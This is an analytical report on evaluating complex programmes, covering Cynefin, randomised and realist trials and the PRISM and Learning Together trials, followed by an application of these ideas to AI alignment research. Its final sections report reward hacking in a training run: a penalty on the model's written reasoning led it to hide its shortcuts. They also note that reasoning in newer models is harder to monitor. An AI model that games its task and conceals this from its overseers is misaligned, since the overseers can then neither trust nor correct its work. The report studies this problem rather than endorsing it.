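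USAID, the United States' aid agency, had similar guidance. It recommended "complexity-aware monitoring" for the parts of a project where staff did not understand cause and effect well, alongside ordinary performance indicators. USAID stopped running aid programmes on 1 July 2025, and the State Department took over those that remained. Other organisations can still use the guidance, but USAID no longer updates it.

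Hertz, Brattander and Rose (2021), in *Complexity-Aware Monitoring and Evaluation*, go further, using Cynefin to argue that an ordinary programme theory suits simple and complicated systems but not complex ones. For complex systems, they propose replacing theories of change with "narratives for change", which participants keep rewriting, and replacing fixed outcomes with "trajectories of interest".

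One example is Bali in the 1970s, where the Green Revolution's planners treated the traditional rice cooperatives as only irrigation systems, although they also coordinated planting through social and spiritual rules. After the planners intervened, rice production fell and pest outbreaks increased.

The Bali case is a good argument for watching effects outside the plan, but a weaker one for giving up fixed outcomes. Rice production was the outcome the planners wanted to improve, and its fall revealed their mistake. If staff can keep rewriting both their account of how the work should succeed and the outcomes it aims for, a funder will find it hard to tell learning from failure. Hertz and colleagues accept that their approach challenges established ideas of accountability, and they want funders and staff to redefine those ideas together.

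### Three criticisms of matching

Martin Reynolds, a systems scholar at Britain's Open University, objects to matching methods narrowly to situations. Systems thinkers often point out that someone has to decide where a situation begins and ends before anyone can classify it. In *Unpacking Complexity*, a talk to the Danish Evaluation Society, Delahais (2025) describes how an evaluator might study one programme that supports entrepreneurs, or start with the entrepreneurs and look at every programme they can use. The first study may involve a few services with clear results, while the second involves many schemes that affect one another.

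An evaluator can answer this objection by stating the boundary used for the classification and checking whether a wider boundary would change the result. If the single programme looks complicated but the whole set of programmes looks complex, the funder can decide which to study. The objection is stronger against evaluators who classify a programme once, from their own point of view, and never revisit the classification.

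Aston and Apgar think evaluators should combine parts of different methods, because no single method does everything well. They reviewed 33 methods and identified ten uses for their parts, such as describing outcomes, testing the strength of evidence and comparing cases. For example, process tracing tests rival explanations well but is weaker at reflecting what local people value. The Most Significant Change method reflects those values well but is weaker at testing rival explanations.

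Evaluators already skip and replace steps in evaluation methods. In outcome harvesting, for example, they often leave out the step in which independent people confirm the reported changes. Without some check, the harvest is little more than a list of claims, so Aston and Apgar suggest using the evidence tests from process tracing.

Aston and Apgar describe a governance programme in Nigeria, PERL, that built up a mixture of evaluation methods over several years. Its staff inherited a template that combined stories of significant change with outcome harvesting. When the British foreign ministry asked them to reassess how rigorous this was, they added process tracing, reviewers from other organisations in the programme and a checklist for comparing each claim with other explanations. Aston and Apgar worked out afterwards how the methods had fitted together. The example shows that evaluators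 can combine parts of methods, but it doesn't show that the mixture led to more accurate conclusions.

The proposal fits the table of aspects, because evaluators can match parts of methods to parts of a programme. *Handling complexity in policy evaluation* also encourages mixing methods. It describes a study that used process tracing, contribution analysis, system mapping, risk analysis and cost-benefit analysis to examine the work of Environment Agency staff inside Greater Manchester's combined authority. However, evaluators who can replace any step may drop the ones that could undermine a result they like. They can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which step will test each claim.

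Delahais makes a more basic criticism, that evaluators look for a method that will solve "a complexity problem" when there are several kinds of complexity. These can lie in the programme, in the ways of studying it, or in the position of the evaluator. Rogers's aspects mainly cover complexity in the programme. Delahais argues that working out which kinds are present is itself a way to evaluate the programme and learn from it.

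His study of the high-speed railway between Paris and Bordeaux shows what the aspects can miss. His team collected claims from newspapers, such as the complaint that Parisians were driving up house prices, and turned them into testable statements. They found that most of the effect on prices had come before the line opened, from investors, many of them local. The regional council that had commissioned the study was negotiating for another line at the time. It attacked the work as not robust enough, then published it unchanged after both sides had signed the contract.

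Matching the method to the programme more closely would not have prevented that dispute. But the railway study also shows the limits of Delahais's argument. Listing the newspapers' claims revealed what people disagreed about, but finding out who had raised the prices required price data.

### Forestry research in the Congo Basin

Delahais's clearest example is an evaluation of research. In 2012 the Center for International Forestry Research (CIFOR) asked his team what its work had contributed to sustainable forest management in the Congo Basin over about twenty years. CIFOR's main funder had called it useless and was threatening to stop its funding, so CIFOR had to show some influence on deforestation, a result far removed from researchers' own work.

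A results chain would have started with CIFOR's projects and publications. Delahais and his colleague Toulemonde started with the forests. They used existing research to describe how forest management had become more sustainable and who had brought about the changes. They then collected about 50 claims about how CIFOR had influenced those people, from its own staff, policymakers and international organisations, and combined them into five:

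- CIFOR had changed how people thought about forestry issues.
- It had supplied data that policymakers and businesses used.
- Its pilot projects and experiments had helped governments to apply new laws.
- It had improved people's ability to design and carry out forestry policy.
- It had helped to put policies into practice, for example through management plans.

War and international trade also affected the forests, but CIFOR was unlikely to have influenced either, so the evaluators acknowledged these causes and did not investigate them further. They tested the remaining claims through case studies of countries and sectors. In each one, they looked for the package of causes behind a change and considered whether a rival explanation was better.

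They then asked whether CIFOR's contribution had been necessary or sufficient. Suppose a government adopts a logging rule because it has CIFOR's maps, a sympathetic minister and pressure from a donor. Together, the three are sufficient for the rule. The maps are necessary if the government would not have adopted the rule without them. This is a counterfactual claim, but the evaluator has no second country for comparison and has to defend it with evidence from the case itself.

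The evaluators started with about 50 claims and identified seven cases in which CIFOR's contribution was necessary or sufficient. Delahais says this allowed CIFOR to show its funders that it had played an important role in slowing deforestation.

A funder learns more from seven cases of this kind than from a count of publications. The other claims may still be true, because CIFOR may have helped bring about changes that would have happened anyway. But the seven cases don't show how many hectares of forest the research saved, or whether another use of the money would have saved more. Some of the claims came from people whose funding was at stake. An evaluator who starts from claims of useful influence could also easily overlook research that nobody used or that misled policymakers.

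### Whether matching improves evaluations

Nobody appears to have tested whether matching methods to aspects produces better evaluations. The British guides rely on expert advice and examples, Aston and Apgar interpret their cases in hindsight, and Hertz and colleagues draw on the literature and their own experience. In Delahais's studies, no second team evaluated the same programme conventionally for comparison.

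Economists have tested individual methods more strictly. In 1986 Robert LaLonde tried to reproduce the results of a randomised trial of a job-training programme using non-randomised comparison groups. The estimates were often far off. Researchers could test matching methods to parts in a similar way by giving several teams the same programmes, asking a random half of the teams to classify the parts before choosing methods, and comparing the two halves' costs and errors.

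Complex parts seldom have a trusted answer, so the researchers would need another standard. They could ask each team to predict what will happen at the next site and then see which predictions come true.

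## Randomised trials of complex interventions

LaLonde used a randomised trial as his standard because trials usually give the most trustworthy estimate of a programme's effect. But *Complex interventions* (Hawe, Shiell and Riley, 2004) reports that some health promotion specialists, including a European working group of the WHO, considered trials inappropriate for complex programmes. They thought that a trial required every site to deliver an identical programme, and that a complex programme works only if each site can adapt it.

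To run a randomised trial of a complex intervention, researchers need people or places they can assign by chance, a control group that the programme doesn't reach, and an outcome they can measure in both groups. They don't need to know how the programme works, and the programme's results don't have to be proportional to effort. But it is harder to tell whether the result will hold elsewhere.

### Randomising people and places

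In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the programme and who doesn't. The two groups then differ at the start only by luck, even in characteristics that nobody thought to measure. If the groups are large, a later difference between them is probably due to the programme.

Researchers can also randomise whole towns, schools or medical practices, which they call cluster randomisation. This is necessary when people in the same place affect one another. In the town of 20,000, for example, the risk of infection falls as more people become protected. If researchers vaccinate a random half of the residents, about 90 of the vaccinated and 320 of the unvaccinated fall ill, which suggests that the vaccine prevented 230 cases. But 1,000 people would have fallen ill without any vaccine, so it prevented 590. The comparison is misleading because the vaccinated residents also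 protected the control group.

If researchers instead randomised many such towns, they would find the full effect of 590 cases per town. Cluster randomisation captures a feedback loop as long as the loop stays inside the cluster. It would have worked badly for river blindness, because flies from untreated rivers could travel hundreds of kilometres into treated areas.

Trials that randomise clusters need more participants than trials that randomise individuals, because people in the same place tend to be alike. Suppose a trial has 40 schools with 150 students each, and 2% of the variation in bullying lies between schools rather than within them. To find how many unrelated students would give the same information, statisticians divide the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of students per school and *ρ* is the share of variation between schools. Here the 6,000 students give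 as much information as about 1,500 unrelated students. Doubling the number of students in each school raises that only to about 1,700, while doubling the number of schools raises it to about 3,000. Researchers cannot randomise who receives a reform that covers a whole country at once.

### What an average effect leaves out

The main result of a trial is normally an average. If a course raises half the students' scores by 5 points and lowers the other half's by 5, the average effect is zero. The Medical Research Council, Britain's public funder of medical research, warns about such null results in its guidance *A framework for development and evaluation of RCTs for complex interventions* (2000). It recommends research before the trial to find out who is likely to benefit and who should not get the programme.

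A positive average also doesn't show that a programme helped more people than it harmed, although Fletcher, Jamal and colleagues (2016) write in *Realist complex intervention science* that an effect size may show this. If 10 people gain 10 points each and 90 lose 1 point each, the average is a gain of 0.1 points. A funder still needs the average to estimate the total benefit of offering the same programme to a similar population.

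Populations are often less similar than they look. Bonell and colleagues (2012), in *Realist randomised controlled trials*, describe youth programmes that combined mentoring, extra lessons and group activities to reduce teenage pregnancy. The programmes worked in New York but not everywhere in the United States, and a similar programme in England may have increased pregnancies. Bonell and colleagues suggest that the English version often replaced normal schooling instead of adding to it. It also brought together teenagers whom staff had judged to be at risk, and they may have been a bad influence on one another.

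These programmes fail the repeatability test, and evaluators know this because they used comparison groups in several places. Trials can therefore help show that a programme is complex, though one successful trial can't rule this out.

### Where researchers locate complexity

The Medical Research Council's 2000 guidance attributes complexity to a programme's components. The harder it is to identify the "active ingredients" and how they relate to one another, the more complex the intervention. A specialist stroke unit, for example, may succeed because of its staff, its equipment or the way it organises care. The guidance proposes a sequence modelled loosely on drug testing, in which researchers develop a theory, model the components, run an exploratory trial, run a main trial and then monitor long-term effects. On this view, a trial is probably the best design if researchers first define what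 they are testing.

A programme with many components may be complicated rather than complex, like sending a rocket to the moon. *From complex social interventions to interventions in complex social systems* (Moore, Evans and colleagues, 2018) makes this point with Glouberman and Zimmerman's examples. *Confusing the concepts of complicated and complex*, a 2011 letter to the *BMJ*, criticises a paper on designing complex interventions for confusing the two. The letter also credits Glouberman and Zimmerman with a fourth category, chaotic, though they described only three kinds of problem.

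Other researchers locate complexity in the system that the programme enters. Shiell, Hawe and Gold (2008), in *Complex interventions or complex systems?*, distinguish complex interventions from complex systems and consider what each implies for economic evaluation. They argue, according to *A systematic literature review of the key challenges for developing the structure* of public health models, that a programme with many components is harder to evaluate but needs no fundamentally different method. An economist can compare its costs and benefits without knowing how it works. A system that adapts, such as a stock market, raises new problems.

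Moore and colleagues apply the second meaning to laws against smoking in public places. Years of publicity about second-hand smoke had changed public opinion before these laws passed. Afterwards, more families stopped smoking at home, and campaigners won bans on smoking in cars with children. The same law might have failed a decade earlier. If complexity lies in the system, a trial can still give an accurate estimate, but only for that system at that moment. The estimate also depends heavily on when researchers measure the outcome.

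Moore and colleagues think that evaluating a whole system may be neither possible nor necessary. Evaluators can instead use what they know about the system to choose the most important uncertainties to study and decide how long to follow people.

Mark Petticrew, a public health researcher in London, proposed in 2011 that there is no true division between simple and complex interventions. According to *Application of the intervention Complexity Assessment Tool for Systematic Reviews*, he argued that simplicity and complexity are perspectives that researchers adopt because they are useful. If he is right, whether a trial is suitable depends on the question being asked, as in the design triangle.

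This explains why people disagree about whether to run a trial of the same programme, but it is incomplete, because whether the New York results carried over to England did not depend on anyone's perspective. In a 2015 conference abstract printed in *Researching Complex Interventions in Health*, Petticrew later described a spectrum with interventions that adapt within their social context at the complex end. That is a difference between the interventions, not just between the researchers' questions.

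### Standardising the function and varying the form

Hawe and colleagues suggest that when trial sites need to adapt a programme, researchers standardise the function of each component and let its form vary. In their example, the function of workshops for general practitioners might be to train them in a particular skill. The table below extends this example to a hypothetical trial in two towns.

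| | Same form | Same function |
|---|---|---|
| What every town must do | Hold a two-hour workshop | Teach doctors to recognise depression in new mothers |
| Town with a large clinic | Two-hour workshop | Two-hour workshop |
| Rural area with scattered doctors | Two-hour workshop, which few attend | A trainer visits each surgery |
| How researchers check delivery | Count the doctors who attended | Test whether the doctors can recognise depression |

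The trial compares towns that had to fulfil the function with towns that did not have to. It measures the effect of asking towns to fulfil that function and helping them do so, rather than the effect of a workshop.

Some evidence supports this approach. Hawe and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 trials of patient education, which found that programmes were more likely to work if, for example, they fitted the individual's learning needs or gave feedback on progress. The purpose of a video mattered more than whether staff used one. *Improving primary care Access in Context and Theory (I-ACT trial)* describes a Scottish trial in which researchers randomised 795 dental practices. Those in the intervention group received feedback on their antibiotic prescribing and could find their own ways to improve it. Their prescribing improved significantly compared with the control group's.

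Hawe and colleagues differ less from the Medical Research Council than they suggest. They quote its advice that practitioners should provide "as close to the same intervention as possible", but the same guidance allows practitioners to adapt a programme within agreed limits, and describes trials in which the content varies substantially between centres.

A weakness of the proposal is that researchers may define a function so loosely that almost any activity fulfils it. Nobody could then copy a successful programme or learn from a failed one. Hawe and colleagues warn against using complexity as an excuse for "anything goes". Researchers can guard against this by writing down before the trial starts how they will check each function and which changes they will not allow.

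### The dispute over realist trials

Tilley, who studied the security cameras, developed realist evaluation with Ray Pawson. In 1997 they argued that researchers who run trials compare outcomes without examining mechanisms. They also thought these researchers should ask for whom and in what circumstances a programme works, instead of whether it works.

One of Pawson and Tilley's examples was compulsory arrest for domestic violence. A trial in Minneapolis found fewer repeat calls to the police when officers arrested the suspect. Later studies in other cities had mixed results, and some found more repeat violence after arrests. Pawson and Tilley suggested that arrest shames people more in places with stable jobs, families and communities.

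Bonell and colleagues accept the question but defend randomised trials. Researchers can't isolate a school programme from the school the way a physicist can isolate gravity from other forces, so they need a control group in the same kind of context without the programme. Suppose HIV infections fall in villages that received a prevention programme. Those villages may have been unusually determined to act, or their rates may have been exceptionally high and due to fall anyway. A plausible account of the mechanism can't rule out either explanation. Bonell and colleagues add that most of Pawson and Tilley's own examples, including the car parks, rely on non-randomised comparison groups.

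They propose "realist trials" that would keep the control group and answer more questions:

- Researchers would test components separately and together. In a factorial trial, some towns might get clinics, some home visits, some both and some neither. If clinics alone avert 300 cases, visits alone 100 and the two together 600, each makes the other more effective.
- They would measure the steps through which they expect the programme to work, as well as the final outcome.
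- They would repeat trials in deliberately different places, using the same measures.
- They would use interviews to suggest explanations and surveys to test them.
- They would judge the programme theory as well as the particular programme.

Marchal and colleagues, including Pawson, replied in 2013 that a realist trial was an oxymoron. According to the I-ACT paper, the critics' objections concern the nature of the mechanisms, the statistical analysis and the mixing of inconsistent philosophies. For a realist, a mechanism includes people's reasoning, such as a thief's fear of arrest, which a questionnaire score in a statistical model may not capture. Fletcher and colleagues, including Bonell, maintain that trials are highly compatible with the philosophy behind realist evaluation.

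Much of this quarrel is about what should be called "realist", and settling it would not change any trial's estimate. The objection to the statistics matters more. Bonell and colleagues cite a trial of parenting classes in which parents' skills, rather than their confidence, seemed to explain why the children behaved better. But the researchers randomised only the classes, so parents whose children were already becoming calmer may have found the skills easier to use. The evidence that the skills improved behaviour is therefore weaker than the evidence that the classes did.

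Testing where a programme works also requires a larger trial. To detect a difference in the programme's effect between two equal-sized groups of schools, researchers need about four times as many schools as they would to detect an overall effect of the same size. The I-ACT team avoided the dispute by using realist ideas to design its trial without calling it a realist trial.

### Learning Together in English schools

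Bonell and other researchers applied many of these ideas in a trial of Learning Together, a programme against bullying and aggression. *The three stages of building and testing mid-level theories* describes how the programme combined fixed processes with local choice. Every school in the programme surveyed its students, set up an action group of staff and students, revised its rules and trained staff in restorative practice, which brings the people in a conflict together to repair the harm. Each action group then chose further actions to suit its school.

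Between 2014 and 2017, the researchers compared 20 state secondary schools that ran the programme with 20 that did not, all of them in south-east England. At the start, 32% of students reported being bullied in the past few months, according to *Staff motivation and schools' capacities to sustain an intervention to prevent bullying*. Bonell and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in 2018. After three years, the average bullying score was 0.29 in the Learning Together schools and 0.34 in the others. The adjusted difference was 0.03 points, or 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.06. The other main outcome, aggression, differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

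NIHR's *Whole school programme can have a small effect on reducing bullying* acknowledges that the effect on bullying is small. The NIHR, which funds health research in Britain, still supports wider use because the programme is fairly cheap and also improved students' mental health. The estimate may be too low because some control schools also used restorative practice, a limitation the researchers mention in LSHTM's *Making UK schools more inclusive places could help reduce bullying*. It could also be too high because students reported the bullying themselves, and those in the programme may have wanted to show that it worked.

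The trial's results included the effects of any feedback inside a school. If less bullying made students more attached to school, and this reduced bullying further, the final scores reflected the whole loop. But we can't tell from the scores how strong the loop was, or whether it existed. A gap that widened between the second and third years could also be due to teachers getting better at restorative practice.

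Emergent outcomes were harder to study, because researchers had to give every school the same questionnaire. A benefit that one action group created would be missing from the results unless a question happened to cover it. *Broader impacts of an intervention to transform school environments on student behaviour*, a later analysis of more of the answers, reported less truancy, e-cigarette use and cyberbullying by students in the programme. It also reported fewer aggressive acts, although the trial's original measure of aggression had shown no clear effect. Randomisation still makes the groups comparable, but it does not prevent chance findings when researchers test many outcomes. Another trial should test these benefits before anyone relies on them.

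### PRISM in Victoria

PRISM, the Program of Resources, Information and Support for Mothers, tried to reduce depression and improve physical health after childbirth in Victoria, Australia. Hawe, Shiell and Riley collaborated on the trial. Researchers randomised 16 municipalities, eight to the programme and eight to a comparison group. As *The power of social connection and support in improving health* explains, the programme trained doctors and nurses, gave mothers an information kit and encouraged mothers to befriend one another. Each municipality in the programme also had a community development officer for two years and a local steering committee to adapt the strategies.

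*PRISM (Program of Resources, Information and Support for Mothers)*, by Lumley, Watson and colleagues (2006), reported the results six months after birth. The researchers sent questionnaires to 18,555 women, and about 60% replied. Of these, 15.7% in the programme communities and 14.9% in the others were probably depressed. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.06, and its 95% confidence interval (0.91 to 1.24) is compatible with anything from a fall in depression of about one percentage point to a rise of about three. Physical health did not differ either.

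The trial therefore gives good evidence that PRISM did not substantially reduce depression across these communities within six months of birth. A case study might have concluded otherwise, because committed local staff and grateful mothers can make a programme look successful. The result also weakens the idea that trials of community programmes fail mainly because researchers standardise the programmes too much, since PRISM's committees could tailor the strategies. But it does not refute Hawe and colleagues, because no community received a rigidly standardised version for comparison.

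If befriending flourished in one community but added to mothers' burdens in another, the average could hide the difference. With only eight programme communities, researchers would have had trouble separating such differences from chance. New friendships may also take more than six months to spread through a community. *Improving Population-Level Maternal Health: A Hard Nut to Crack?* (Small, Watson and colleagues, 2014) examined longer-term outcomes.

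A parallel project, EcoPRISM, could look for outcomes that nobody had specified. Its researchers studied the economics of the programme and how it fitted into each community. For *A typology of practice narratives*, they collected the community development officers' accounts of their work. Such accounts can show what happened in one town, but the trial provides the evidence on whether the programme made mothers healthier.

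As the Camden trial showed, a null result is more useful if researchers have also measured the steps towards the outcome. In *Theory of Change*, De Silva, Breuer and colleagues (2014) recommend at least one indicator for every step in the programme theory. In their trials of counselling for depressed mothers in India and Pakistan, they planned to test whether the counsellors had learned the necessary skills, instead of only counting how many had attended training.

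### What current guidance asks of evaluators

The Medical Research Council revised its framework in the 2000s and replaced it in 2021, together with the NIHR. Skivington, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions*, now locate complexity in both the programme and its interaction with the context. They ask researchers to choose among four overlapping perspectives, which they illustrate with vaccines:

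| Perspective | Main question | Study of a vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Does it work in ideal conditions? | Measure the immune response and safety |
| Effectiveness | Does it work in ordinary conditions? | Measure whether a vaccination programme prevents disease |
| Theory-based | What works in which circumstances, and how? | Find out why the programme's success varies between places |
| Systems | How do the programme and the system adapt to each other? | Track how vaccination, the risk of infection and willingness to accept the vaccine affect one another |

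Trials suit the first two perspectives best, but they can also contribute to the others. In a trial of ASSIST, a programme that trained influential students to discourage smoking, researchers found that it worked particularly well in close communities with a single secondary school. This fits the theory that new habits spread through regular contact between friends.

Skivington and colleagues divide research into development, feasibility, evaluation and implementation, though a project can start with any of these phases or repeat one. In every phase, researchers should answer six questions:

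1. How does the programme interact with its context?
2. What is the programme theory?
3. How can the research include the views of the people affected?
4. What are the main uncertainties?
5. How can the programme be improved?
6. What are its costs and consequences compared with the alternatives?

The answers determine whether the researchers continue, go back or stop. Skivington and colleagues recognise that narrow questions get more precise answers, but they want researchers to answer the questions that matter most to decision-makers. This is good advice as long as researchers also report how uncertain the broader answers are. A minister may prefer a confident story about how a whole system changed, even a wrong one, to a small, reliable estimate.

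The systems perspective matters most when people adapt to a policy. Skivington and colleagues describe a ban on discounts for buying several alcoholic drinks together. Retailers responded by selling single drinks at the discounted price. An evaluator who compared areas with and without the ban would include this response in the estimated effect. To explain why the ban achieved less than its designers expected, the evaluator would also have to study the retailers.

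In 2023, *Guidance on the use of complex systems models for economic evaluations* (Breeze, Squires and colleagues) addressed the economic side of the problem that Shiell, one of its co-authors, had raised in 2008. Simulation models can extend an evaluation to years and places that no trial has covered, but their forecasts depend on assumptions about how people will respond. Researchers can test some of those assumptions by predicting a new trial's results before seeing them.

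## Technical alignment research: difficult problems and complex problems

The youth programmes that worked in New York were easy to describe but hard to repeat. A mathematical theorem can be the opposite, because its first proof may take centuries to find but then holds for everyone. Alignment researchers argue a lot about how difficult their problem is, and an evaluator could easily mistake a very difficult problem for a complex one.

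Around 1637, the mathematician Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles produced the first proof in 1995, which ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, wrote a proof that a computer can check from start to finish. Claude took 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

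Fermat's Last Theorem was extremely difficult to prove, but it was not complex in Glouberman and Zimmerman's sense. Studying numbers doesn't change them, and anyone who checks the proof again will get the same result. Difficulty is how much effort, skill or new knowledge a first success takes, whereas complexity concerns how much that success helps with the next attempt. Some easy things are complex. Many people can host a good dinner party, but the same guests and menu may produce a dull evening a month later.

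The search for new research results can be unpredictable even when the results are permanent, so evaluators have to be especially careful about what they count as the next attempt. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem will always be valid, but a funder who had paid for it could not have expected him to prove another famous conjecture with the next grant.

### How alignment researchers describe their problem

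In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph of how hard AI safety might be. Its scale runs from trivial problems through the steam engine and the Apollo moon programme to P versus NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Three curves show different views of how likely each level of difficulty is.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses this scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current language models pretty well aligned. If developers can detect and evaluate all the remaining problems, alignment is no harder than the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. But he thinks alignment could still be as hard as Apollo, and says researchers have seen little evidence against this.

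Others have tried to make the scale more precise. Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, divides it into ten steps. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* expresses Olah's marks in person-years, estimating that steam engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 over two centuries and Apollo a couple of orders of magnitude more.

None of the marks on Olah's scale represents a complex problem. Engineers learned to keep the pressure in a boiler below the point where it explodes, and what they learned also applied to the next boiler. Apollo landed on the moon in six of seven attempts, and Glouberman and Zimmerman use a moon rocket as their example of a complicated problem. An answer to P versus NP would be a theorem, like Fermat's Last Theorem. Two researchers could therefore agree on where alignment belongs on the scale and still disagree about whether a method that works on one model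 will work on the next.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, also used rockets as an analogy. His dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* imagines a world where engineers have learned basic rocketry by trial and error but don't know calculus or Newton's laws. They can't aim for the moon until somebody works out the theory, however many rockets they launch. The dialogue explains what Yudkowsky thinks alignment research lacks, but gives no evidence that alignment resembles rocketry. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* replies that theory would have been useful but far from enough, because a moon landing involved many other problems, often at least as hard. Both versions of the analogy are about how difficult the problem is. The laws of motion are the same for every launch, so once engineers know them, the problem is complicated rather than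 complex.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in 2022 that AI systems and the research community around them are complex systems, with parts too interconnected to study separately and too organised for statistics to average out. They wanted safety researchers to value indirect contributions, such as a better safety culture, as well as direct technical ones. In his 2024 textbook chapter *Complex Systems*, Hendrycks adds that interventions in such systems often have unintended side effects.

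*Bounded Alignment* (2025) describes a generally intelligent AI agent and its environment as complex systems that change each other, and concludes that perfect alignment is an unrealistic goal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that harm can emerge from the interactions of many people and AI systems, even if no single system is misaligned. Safety would then require permanent work, as public health does.

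However, a complex system doesn't always create a complex problem. The immune system has many interacting parts, yet a vaccine that passed its trials will usually work in other places too. To show that alignment is complex, researchers would need evidence that methods often fail when developers move them to a new model, or that models and people adapt to them unpredictably. Großmann's argument is more convincing about a whole society that uses AI than about any particular alignment technique.

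### Applying the six questions

Few published works apply Cynefin to alignment. One exception is *"AI Alignment" isn't a problem — it's a myth*, from the newsletter Untangled. Its author co-founded a digital development centre at USAID, where every programme had a "logical framework", a form of results chain. These frameworks encouraged staff to think they could tie each intervention to a specific result. The article attributes the same belief to people who hope to solve alignment, and argues that AI enters an unordered world where people have to experiment and keep adjusting.

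That is a reasonable warning against drawing a single causal chain from a training method to a good outcome for society. But Untangled treats alignment as one problem instead of classifying its parts.

Other writers have applied similar ideas to related subjects. *Why GenAI-based coding agents are a complex domain in Cynefin* (2026) is about how software developers adopt AI tools. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) takes lessons from a project on student dropout at an Argentine university and applies them to governing AI. Neither paper classifies the parts of technical alignment research, so the answers in the next table are a new application of the six diagnostic questions. The companies that did the work have not classified it this way.

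| Question | Proofs about software | Penalties in training | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many organisations have to cooperate? | Few, and outsiders can rerun the check | Usually one developer | Usually one developer, because outsiders seldom have full access to its models |
| Must several paths succeed? | Yes: the proof, the checker and the description of the machine must all be right | Yes: the model must take fewer shortcuts and stay open about the rest | Yes: the tool must be accurate, and someone must act on what it finds |
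| Does it work differently in different places? | No | Perhaps: one model may stop cheating and another hide it | Perhaps: researchers have to fit the tool to each model |
| Are there loops or thresholds? | Not in the proof | Yes: the model changes in response to its score | Only if findings influence training |
| Could anyone name the outcomes beforehand? | Yes: the theorem states them | Partly | Yes for a monitor, but often not for basic research |
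| Does success carry over? | Yes for the same program, and probably for similar ones | Uncertain | The method may carry over, but findings about one model may not |

### Proofs about software

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and nobody can try them all, since even a 64-byte file has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible contents.

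Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 places where test programs feed data into the libraries. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one kind of chip and operating system.

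Within those limits, using a finished proof is simple because anyone can rerun the check. Producing one is complicated, but 123 successes suggest that Claude could do it again for a similar library. To estimate how likely that is, an evaluator would also need to know how many libraries Claude attempted and how the team chose them.

The description of the machine matters because a proof covers nothing outside it. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, with random data. The tests revealed a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof. The proof about zlib was still valid, but attackers could have reached users through the software beneath it. Attackers look for such gaps and change their methods when defenders close one. Securing a whole computer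 system can therefore be a complex problem even though each proof inside it is permanent.

These libraries are ordinary software, so the proofs don't show that any AI model is aligned. The proofs may still help developers contain a misaligned model by removing weaknesses it could exploit. To prove that a model is aligned, someone would first have to write down mathematically what its users intend. Großmann doubts that human values are stable and identifiable enough for this. If he is right, better proof tools won't be enough, because there would still be no specification to check the model against.

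### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers who can't prove that a model is aligned have to influence its behaviour through training and then look for problems. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps developers notice reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The accident occurred in a small training run that was not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

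- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. An evaluator who drew a results chain from the penalty to fewer mentions to fewer shortcuts, and measured only the mentions, would have reported a great success.

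This resembles the nurses who met their target in the prosperous districts, but it is worse in one respect, because the penalty damaged the record. The nurses' records stayed accurate, so an auditor could have worked out what went wrong.

Google also reports a similar run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more shortcuts, because Google reports the comparison only for mentions. Two runs also can't show how much the result would vary by chance.

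Although the model adapted to the penalty, the problem may still be complicated rather than complex. If penalties on reasoning nearly always teach models to hide shortcuts, developers can learn that rule once and apply it to every later model. Google already avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The problem becomes complex if each new model finds a different way to hide what it is doing, so that rules learned from the previous model no longer help.

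### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. The team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A group at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

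One of Anthropic's reasons is that written reasoning may become a less useful guide to what models are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An oversight method that worked well on one generation therefore worked less well on the next, even without an accidental penalty.

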